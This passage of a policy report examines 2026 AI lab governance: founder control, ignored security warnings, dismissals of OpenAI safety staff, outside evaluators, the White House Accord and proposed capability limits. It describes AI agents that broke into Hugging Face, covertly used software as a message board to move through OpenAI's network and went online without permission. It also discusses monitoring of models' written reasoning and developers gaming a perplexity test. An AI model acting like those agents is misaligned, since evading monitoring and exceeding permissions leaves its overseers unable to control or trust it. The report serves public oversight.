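The case for founder control is that shareholders usually want speed, and a leader they cannot fire can go slower. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). A public benefit charter lets directors turn down such an offer, and doing so is much safer when outsiders can't outvote the founders. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its filing, which describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan, 2026, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*).

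Anthropic's training delay is the best evidence for this view because it came just after the public offering, when most companies would be eager to impress investors. The new shareholders could not have voted the delay down, but they don't seem to have wanted to, since the share price rose. The founders' protection was therefore not really tested.

The other founder-led companies provide much less support. Musk had about as much freedom to slow his company as any executive could have, yet xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, which is hard to blame on shareholder pressure. At Google, Brin used his influence to urge staff to catch up with competitors. The founders had put the motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus when Google went public in 2004, but it was never legally binding, and the founders' control did not stop the company from rushing Bard to market.

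Some people defend founder control by pointing to stock returns. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may have let only the most promising founders keep control, which would explain some of the gap. In any case, the returns could have come from patience or from recklessness that happened to pay off.

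Founder control makes a company's behavior depend more heavily on the beliefs of one person or a small group. If Amodei fears a disaster enough to stop, he has a good chance of being able to, but ordinary shareholders also cannot prevent him from deciding that Anthropic must race because its rivals are worse. Seven companies are too few to show whether founder control makes restraint more or less likely on average. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, and their records are neither clearly better nor worse than those of Alphabet and Meta.

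Anthropic's combination of founder control and a trust that appoints directors is more promising than founder control alone, because the founders can resist investors who want a faster launch, and the trust's directors could in theory resist founders who want one. But the trust has never publicly overruled the founders. It will be more credible once it has kept its majority of board seats filled for a year or two.

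Even with the votes to delay a launch, a company must be able to pay for the delay. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills and missed commitments to customers. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Losing an entire quarter's revenue would use up about 13% of that cash, and delaying one model would cost far less. Its roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power would make a long stop much harder.

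OpenAI has less room because it is losing money and needs investors' money to pay for its computers. Its directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions, but they still have to keep the company running. Sutskever made the same point about OpenAI's early years when he testified, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer."

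## Safety staff, internal warnings and dismissals

The staff who study, test and secure the models are the most likely to notice a danger that a board should hear about. Most of them can only recommend a delay.

### Who can block a release

A chief scientist influences what a company researches but usually has no veto over what it sells. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, could vote to fire Altman in 2023 only because he also sat on the company's board.

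OpenAI's head of preparedness and its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the preparedness team's tests, also have advisory roles. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not name the group's members, so outsiders cannot judge how free they are to disagree with Altman.

A security chief has more direct power over experiments, because someone who controls access to the computers can shut a test down. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, employees said that Brockman and the security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of OpenAI's daily security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved. The company's leaders still decide whether to release a finished model.

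Members of the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. But when OpenAI created the committee in 2024, most members were company executives, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024). They included the heads of preparedness and security, whose work the committee was supposed to check. By April 2025, only two of the five staff members still had the same or similar jobs, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

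Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closer to having a veto, because under company policy the officer and the chief executive make the decision together. No public record shows the two disagreeing.

### The 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on what it called superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Keeping the promise would have been a sacrifice, because chips running safety experiments cannot train or serve products at the same time.

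Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had not given the team the 20% share of computing power it had promised. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said that its share never came close to 20% and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

The promise was too vague to audit precisely. OpenAI did not say how much the team would get each year, and it based the 20% on its supply in July 2023. If that supply later grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of the total. OpenAI could also have argued that it still had three years to deliver, but it could no longer argue this after it dissolved the team in May 2024.

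Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. According to Fortune (2024), Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and he accused it of neglecting safety culture in favor of "shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This fits what Fortune's sources said, though he or his colleagues may have been among those sources. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks.

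Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly 30 employees who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left by August. He could not explain every departure, but he suspected that many of his former colleagues shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and was not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks.

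### Contracts that barred criticism

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The contract also forbade them to mention that it existed, so for years outsiders could learn very little from former employees' silence. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

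Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, which he said OpenAI had never carried out. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. He may have signed without reading closely, but the threat could keep people quiet whether or not he knew about it. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

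In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also barred criticism, and said Anthropic would not enforce those terms. Anthropic's terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's because they were not tied to shares that people had already earned.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticizes the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness but offering few details. That is a fair criticism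 of the letter as evidence, although people still bound by confidentiality agreements can hardly supply the details.

California's SB 53 has since given some of these employees legal protection. It bars developers from retaliating against staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report certain dangers to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. The law does not obviously protect someone who takes the same concern to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

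### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. This account comes from *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of a report by the New York Times, which had seen the messages.

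OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and that it acted promptly on reported problems, according to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). With this general assurance, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that executives put the schedule first.

The company had already admitted to missing other warnings. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, describes a technical report that OpenAI published in August. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff traced it to AI agents that had turned a piece of software into a message board and were using it to move through OpenAI's network. The employees on call decided they did not need to stop the test. A month earlier, another team had noticed an agent using the same message board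 and agents going online without permission. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

The employees on call apparently had the power to stop the test on June 27 and misjudged the danger. Giving safety staff more authority would not have helped much here, but a clearer rule about when to stop might have. OpenAI later issued such a rule, an instruction to halt work if staff cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes. Nothing in Sabin's account suggests that a launch date influenced the decision in June, so the emails are still the only direct evidence that OpenAI's schedule overrode a warning.

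These two employees had complained specifically about monitoring, and after the attack OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring at considerable cost. Their complaint therefore had substance, and the company could have acted on it months earlier. Hindsight can still make a warning look more compelling than it was, because employees of a large company raise many concerns and a reporter can usually find one that came true after an accident. Executives who stopped work for every warning would never release anything.

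OpenAI's security problems may have causes other than competition. Five people said staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some of the carelessness may have come from habits the company formed as a small laboratory and failed to change as it grew.

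### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said that the three had violated its rules on sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose details or connect the dismissals with METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said that the firings were "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

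The researchers gave their account in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

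Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT department had not removed it when she asked. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, so people can check it for signs of bad intentions, but new designs could make that reasoning unreadable. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, and board members and senior executives knew about the work. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

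The two sides agree on some of the facts. Wang agrees that she opened a sensitive email, and Korbak agrees that he talked to METR about a confidential investigation. The two sides disagree about whether these actions were misconduct or part of the employees' jobs. To decide, an outsider would need the company's rules at the time and the messages. OpenAI has published neither, though it may have good reasons, such as the privacy of its staff. The public record does not establish that the three deserved dismissal or that OpenAI punished them for raising concerns.

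OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo about protecting the company's secrets from foreign spies, and he said human resources gave him an official warning for it, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. Two disputes do not prove a pattern of retaliation. People who work on security and outside evaluation also handle more confidential material than most, so they have more chances to break the rules.

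The dismissals can discourage warnings even if they were justified. Other employees cannot read the files, but they can see that two people who worked closely with outsiders on safety lost their jobs. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI announced that METR would be one of four embedded evaluators.

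### Disputes at other developers

Google had a similar conflict before the current race began. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on AI ethics, refused to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models unless Google met certain conditions. She said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. As at OpenAI, outsiders could see that an employee had broken a rule, but they couldn't tell whether the company would have fired a less troublesome employee for it.

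People who resign over AI risk do not always blame their employer. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without worrying about the effect on the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly.

Many of the people who left Google DeepMind in 2026 did not leave in protest. Fortune (2026) reported that they went to OpenAI, Anthropic or companies of their own. These moves transfer skills to competitors, so they are more likely to speed up the race than to restrain it.

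Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, reported in December 2023 that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures, and asked Microsoft to withdraw it until it was safer. Microsoft kept the product available, and its lawyers told Jones to delete a public letter urging OpenAI, which made the underlying model, to suspend that model. Jones complained to the Federal Trade Commission in March 2024. Microsoft blocked some prompts only after CNBC reported the complaint.

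There is less evidence about Meta and xAI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI, though it said they would continue to support responsible development. CNN reported in January 2026 that several members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before Grok began producing large numbers of sexualized images of real people. The timing looks bad but does not prove that they had warned anyone or left in protest.

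### The staff letter of July 2026

A letter from staff of several competing developers is better evidence of what AI workers believe than any one resignation. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 people published "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Like Amodei, they worried that automated AI research could advance faster than humans can control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work.

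The letter did not ask any company to slow down, which made it easy for an employer to support. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed it, and Anthropic endorsed it. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI said that the world might one day need to pace AI's progress. The next day, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

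Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reproduces an estimate of how many employees had signed by that evening:

| Employer | Signers | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Google's figure is too high for the company as a whole, because the staff total covers only a small part of its workforce while the signers include people from other parts, such as its cloud business. The ranking is also a poor measure of how worried each company's staff are, because signing was safest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, and many people elsewhere may not have heard about the letter in time.

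The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* includes 62 people from Meta and at least one each from Microsoft and Amazon. About 24% of all signers withheld their names, so some may have feared consequences even though the request was mild. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) listed xAI among the signers' employers, so at least one person there may have signed later.

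Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the letter for understating the danger. Its cautious wording probably helped attract so many senior people, but it also makes their signatures weak evidence of what they would give up.

An earlier letter asked employers to make a real sacrifice. It urged Google and OpenAI to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies eventually signed, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. AI workers will therefore sometimes challenge their employers together, at least when the request is clear and a competitor has already refused.

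### What a resignation costs and what it reveals

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward superintelligence that could improve itself. He told Axios (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Those shares could have been worth a great deal, as Anthropic was about to go public.

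Resignations like Coxon's are hard to dismiss as publicity for the employer because they are costly to the person who resigns. Giving up a fortune is evidence that someone is sincere, but their forecast can still be mistaken. Leike gave up less, since he soon had a senior job at a competitor, yet his complaint about computing power was more useful to outsiders because other people could confirm it.

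Coxon's colleagues did not dispute his main point. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but still planned to keep building. All three apparently thought the danger was serious, but they differed over whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it.

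Resignations by safety staff can also make a company less cautious. If the most worried tenth of a safety team resigns, those who remain are less worried on average, and the next warning may never reach the board. Employees who stay can still refuse to work on a project or argue for a delay, but outsiders rarely hear about it when they succeed.

The number of public departures is a bad way to compare companies. OpenAI has had the most visible disputes, but it also gets a lot of press attention and has released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. A company with stricter contracts or few safety staff would have fewer public resignations even if it ignored more warnings.

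Coxon's resignation had more visible effects in Washington than on Anthropic's plans. Within three days, members of Congress were calling for urgent action on AI, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

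## Whether one firm can slow its rivals

A company that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own models. Its competitors might also slow down because they follow its example, because they agree to a common limit, or because a government makes them. Amodei has argued for all three routes, which have had very different results so far.

### The race to the top

Amodei's theory of the race to the top assumes that some people reward responsible behavior. Skilled researchers choose an employer partly for its safety practices, and some customers and journalists care about them too. Competitors notice what they are losing and copy those practices. Amodei says the leading company has the most influence, though a company further back still has some. If he is right, the industry is safer than it would be without Anthropic.

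Two other parts of the theory do not depend on rewards. Other developers can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses can help the public oversee the industry.

Recruits plausibly care about safety, since Jan Leike joined Anthropic soon after criticizing OpenAI's safety culture. But Mowshowitz worries that people who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise a safety practice that had little to do with their decision. The company they turned down could then overestimate how much recruits care about safety, though he thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

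The evidence that competitors copy what they hear about is weaker, because Amodei does not name the practices or the companies. Copying should also depend on how much a developer has to give up. A developer that loses researchers over a missing safety report can write one, but it is unlikely to sacrifice three months of progress to win the same people. Competitors have not copied pauses so far. Anthropic kept training when OpenAI paused in August, and Google released four models in the two months after OpenAI's second pause.

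Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this draws competitors into both races. He argues that a company could set a good example from second place, and he considers Anthropic's standards much too low to justify the extra speed.

Anthropic has described its position as "a calculated bet", in a passage quoted by Lawfare. The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. But if Anthropic's own progress makes powerful AI arrive sooner, its arrival depends partly on what Anthropic does. The bet succeeds only if the extra influence Anthropic gains by leading reduces risk by more than the extra speed increases it. Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz quantifies either effect.

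### Embedded evaluators

The best recent test of the theory is the practice of hosting embedded evaluators, which Amodei publicly asked others to copy. In September 2026, he committed Anthropic to hosting them and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

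Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators monitor how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The third measure would be especially useful for checking a promise to slow down, because a company could delay a launch while moving more chips to the next model without its customers knowing.

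On October 15, Anthropic announced that its embedded evaluators included six people from METR. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. What counts as "narrow" is debatable, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a few weeks' delay could matter a great deal if an evaluator found a problem just before a launch.

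OpenAI adopted a version of Anthropic's practice about a month later, as Amodei's theory would predict. But it had other reasons to do so. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, before Amodei made his proposal. The White House Accord, which OpenAI signed in September, calls for outside evaluators. And after firing METR's technical contact, OpenAI had reason to show that it would keep working with METR.

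Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI do not appear to have announced anything comparable, though they may still do so, since only a few weeks have passed. Embedded evaluators don't slow a company down by themselves, so even if every developer adopted them, that would not show that one firm's example can lead its rivals to make a real sacrifice.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord

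Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members share safety research and information about threats, but the forum does not decide how fast they may develop AI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence involved the companies' leaders more directly. Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, does not list anyone from Microsoft or Amazon. The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

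- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

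These layers could catch a company that neglects its own safety rules, but they would not slow one that follows them, because none limits how capable a model may become or how soon the company may release the next one. The fourth layer is weaker at Meta and SpaceX, where the founder can replace directors who oppose him.

Amodei and the White House disagree about what the accord achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Altman has since cited the promise to set standards to support a much more ambitious idea.

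### A shared limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November that developers agree to limits on capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability a model gives to each correct word, where the average is a geometric mean. If a model gives three correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and their average is the cube root of that, 1/4. Its perplexity is therefore 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the first model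 and 0.69 for the second.

Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects further transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

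The exact position of the limit would matter. OpenAI published scores for 13 models, measured on text from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would have needed about eleven months to go from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but would need only about seven weeks at the new one. Negotiators who moved the limit by 0.02 to reach a compromise would lose about as much time as Anthropic's pretraining delay was meant to provide.

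Altman and Brockman endorsed perplexity as a measure on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

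Those gaps make the proposal little more than cheap talk for now. Even in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, companies would need to know what they were promising and whether their rivals were keeping the promise. Perplexity could help with the second problem because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, often well before release. OpenAI's chart included an unreleased model.

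OpenAI's plans also conflict with its calls for restraint. In a post earlier in 2026, it called for coordinated action that could include slowing frontier development. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* notes that the same post listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three core goals. Such a researcher could make AI progress too fast for people to control.

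### What perplexity leaves out

Anthropic replied on December 4 by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but raised three objections to using pretraining loss as a limit.

His first objection is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

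| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o3 is much more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's scores also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

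Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the number through how they train a model or format the test. Such a limit gives a company a reason to make its model look worse at predicting text than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could easily do this while barely hurting the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim replied that most plausible alternatives would be even easier to manipulate, though he agreed that deliberately sabotaging a particular test would be simple.

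Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He would rather combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Comparing companies is harder still, because models differ in how they split text into pieces called tokens, and perplexity is usually an average per token. Suppose two models each give the same phrase a probability of 1/16. If one splits the phrase into two tokens and the other into four, their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predicted the phrase equally well. Claude uses more tokens per word than OpenAI's models, so Davidmanheim warned that a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to the limit. OpenAI staff answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting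 for this would be easy. Measuring perplexity per character would remove much of the problem, but the companies would still need to use the same test text.

Each company's argument suits its own interests. Anthropic had the top-ranked model in late November, so a limit on capability would probably have stopped it before OpenAI, and an unadjusted perplexity limit would have made this more likely. Anthropic prefers measures that would be harder to turn into a single limit. Their technical points are still worth taking seriously, and OpenAI's disclosure put it at some disadvantage because competitors now know more about its progress.

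The exchange also supports part of Amodei's theory, although OpenAI set the example. Anthropic published its curve twelve days after OpenAI did. Cotra, at METR, had hoped other companies would follow, and Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic and Google to do so. Public pressure and a wish to respond in kind may have mattered more than recruits or customers.

### Where the other companies stand

Few of the other companies have taken a clear public position on limiting capability.

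| Company | Signed the White House Accord? | Announced embedded evaluators? | Position on shared limits to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Proposes them, based partly on perplexity |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Supports pacing, with several measures and a law |
| Google | Yes | None identified | None identified, but Hassabis said in January he might favor a pause that everyone joined |
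| Meta | Yes | None identified | None identified; Zuckerberg has stressed audits |
| SpaceX/xAI | Yes | None identified | None identified, though Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause |
| Microsoft | No | None identified | None identified |
| Amazon | No | None identified | None identified |
| Nvidia | Yes | None identified | None identified |

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Zuckerberg, at the signing of the accord, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Huang said that safety is how companies earn trust. Both remarks are compatible with developing AI as fast as possible.

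Meta and xAI have apparently not asked for a limit, even though one could let them catch up while the leaders waited. They may doubt that the leaders would stop, or expect to be in front by the time a limit applied. Nvidia sells chips to all of these companies, so it would probably lose sales if a limit led them to train fewer or smaller models.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

An agreement among companies on a limit could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts can fine a company up to $100 million for a criminal violation and send individuals to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times their losses.

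In antitrust terms, an agreed delay looks harmful because customers get a better product later than they would if the companies competed. In 1969, the US government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition on cleaning diesel exhaust. Those agreements made cars dirtier and a pacing agreement would be meant to make AI safer, but in each case competitors would be restricting technical progress together.

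Some of the law is settled. A company may slow down on its own, and competitors may jointly ask Congress to regulate them all. Competitors can generally share safety research too, as long as they don't also coordinate prices or product plans. But good intentions do not excuse an agreement that suppresses competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defense of its ban on competitive bidding, which was that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

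A president's encouragement isn't enough either. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity merely because federal officials had known about or tacitly approved their buying program, which Congress had not authorized. The White House Accord would therefore give its signatories little protection if their regular meetings produced an agreement to delay models.

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about how courts would treat a narrower safety agreement. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without examining their effects, but they weigh the benefits and harms of many others. Courts might allow companies to agree on a shared test for biological weapons risk, because the companies could still compete in other ways and customers want safe products. An agreement not to train models above a certain capability looks much more like a cap on output.

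Kaplan describes OpenAI's idea as one that developers could adopt "individually", which may be legally important because companies that independently make the same choice have not made an agreement. But even a public suggestion can lead to legal action. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using an earnings call to invite its only rival to collude.

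Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The government could provide it in several ways:

- Congress could require every developer to respect the same limit, so that no agreement between them would be necessary.
- Congress could exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law.
- The president could use the Defense Production Act, which protects companies that follow voluntary agreements made under close government supervision. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.
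- The Justice Department could review a proposed agreement and say that it did not intend to sue. This is the quickest option but also the weakest, because it does not stop states or customers from suing.

If an exemption lets a few large companies agree to slow down, they might also use it to keep prices high or newcomers out. Any exemption should therefore be narrow and temporary, and officials should attend the meetings and publish what the companies agree to.

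### Amodei's five principles

A law could also bind companies that would never join an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the defection of one company is enough to put the public at risk even if all the others are careful. In June, he had already called for mandatory tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay proposes five elements for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

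- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using it internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
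- A waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, would limit the use of a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
- The government would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three would mostly help outsiders see and stop dangerous projects. Only the last two directly address speed, and they are the least precise. The waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements instead of one large one. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to measure the pace of the whole industry, the same problem that makes perplexity contentious.

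Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. These positions make the proposal look less like an attempt to shield companies through federal law.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal has been received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now be willing to cooperate.

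### The China objection

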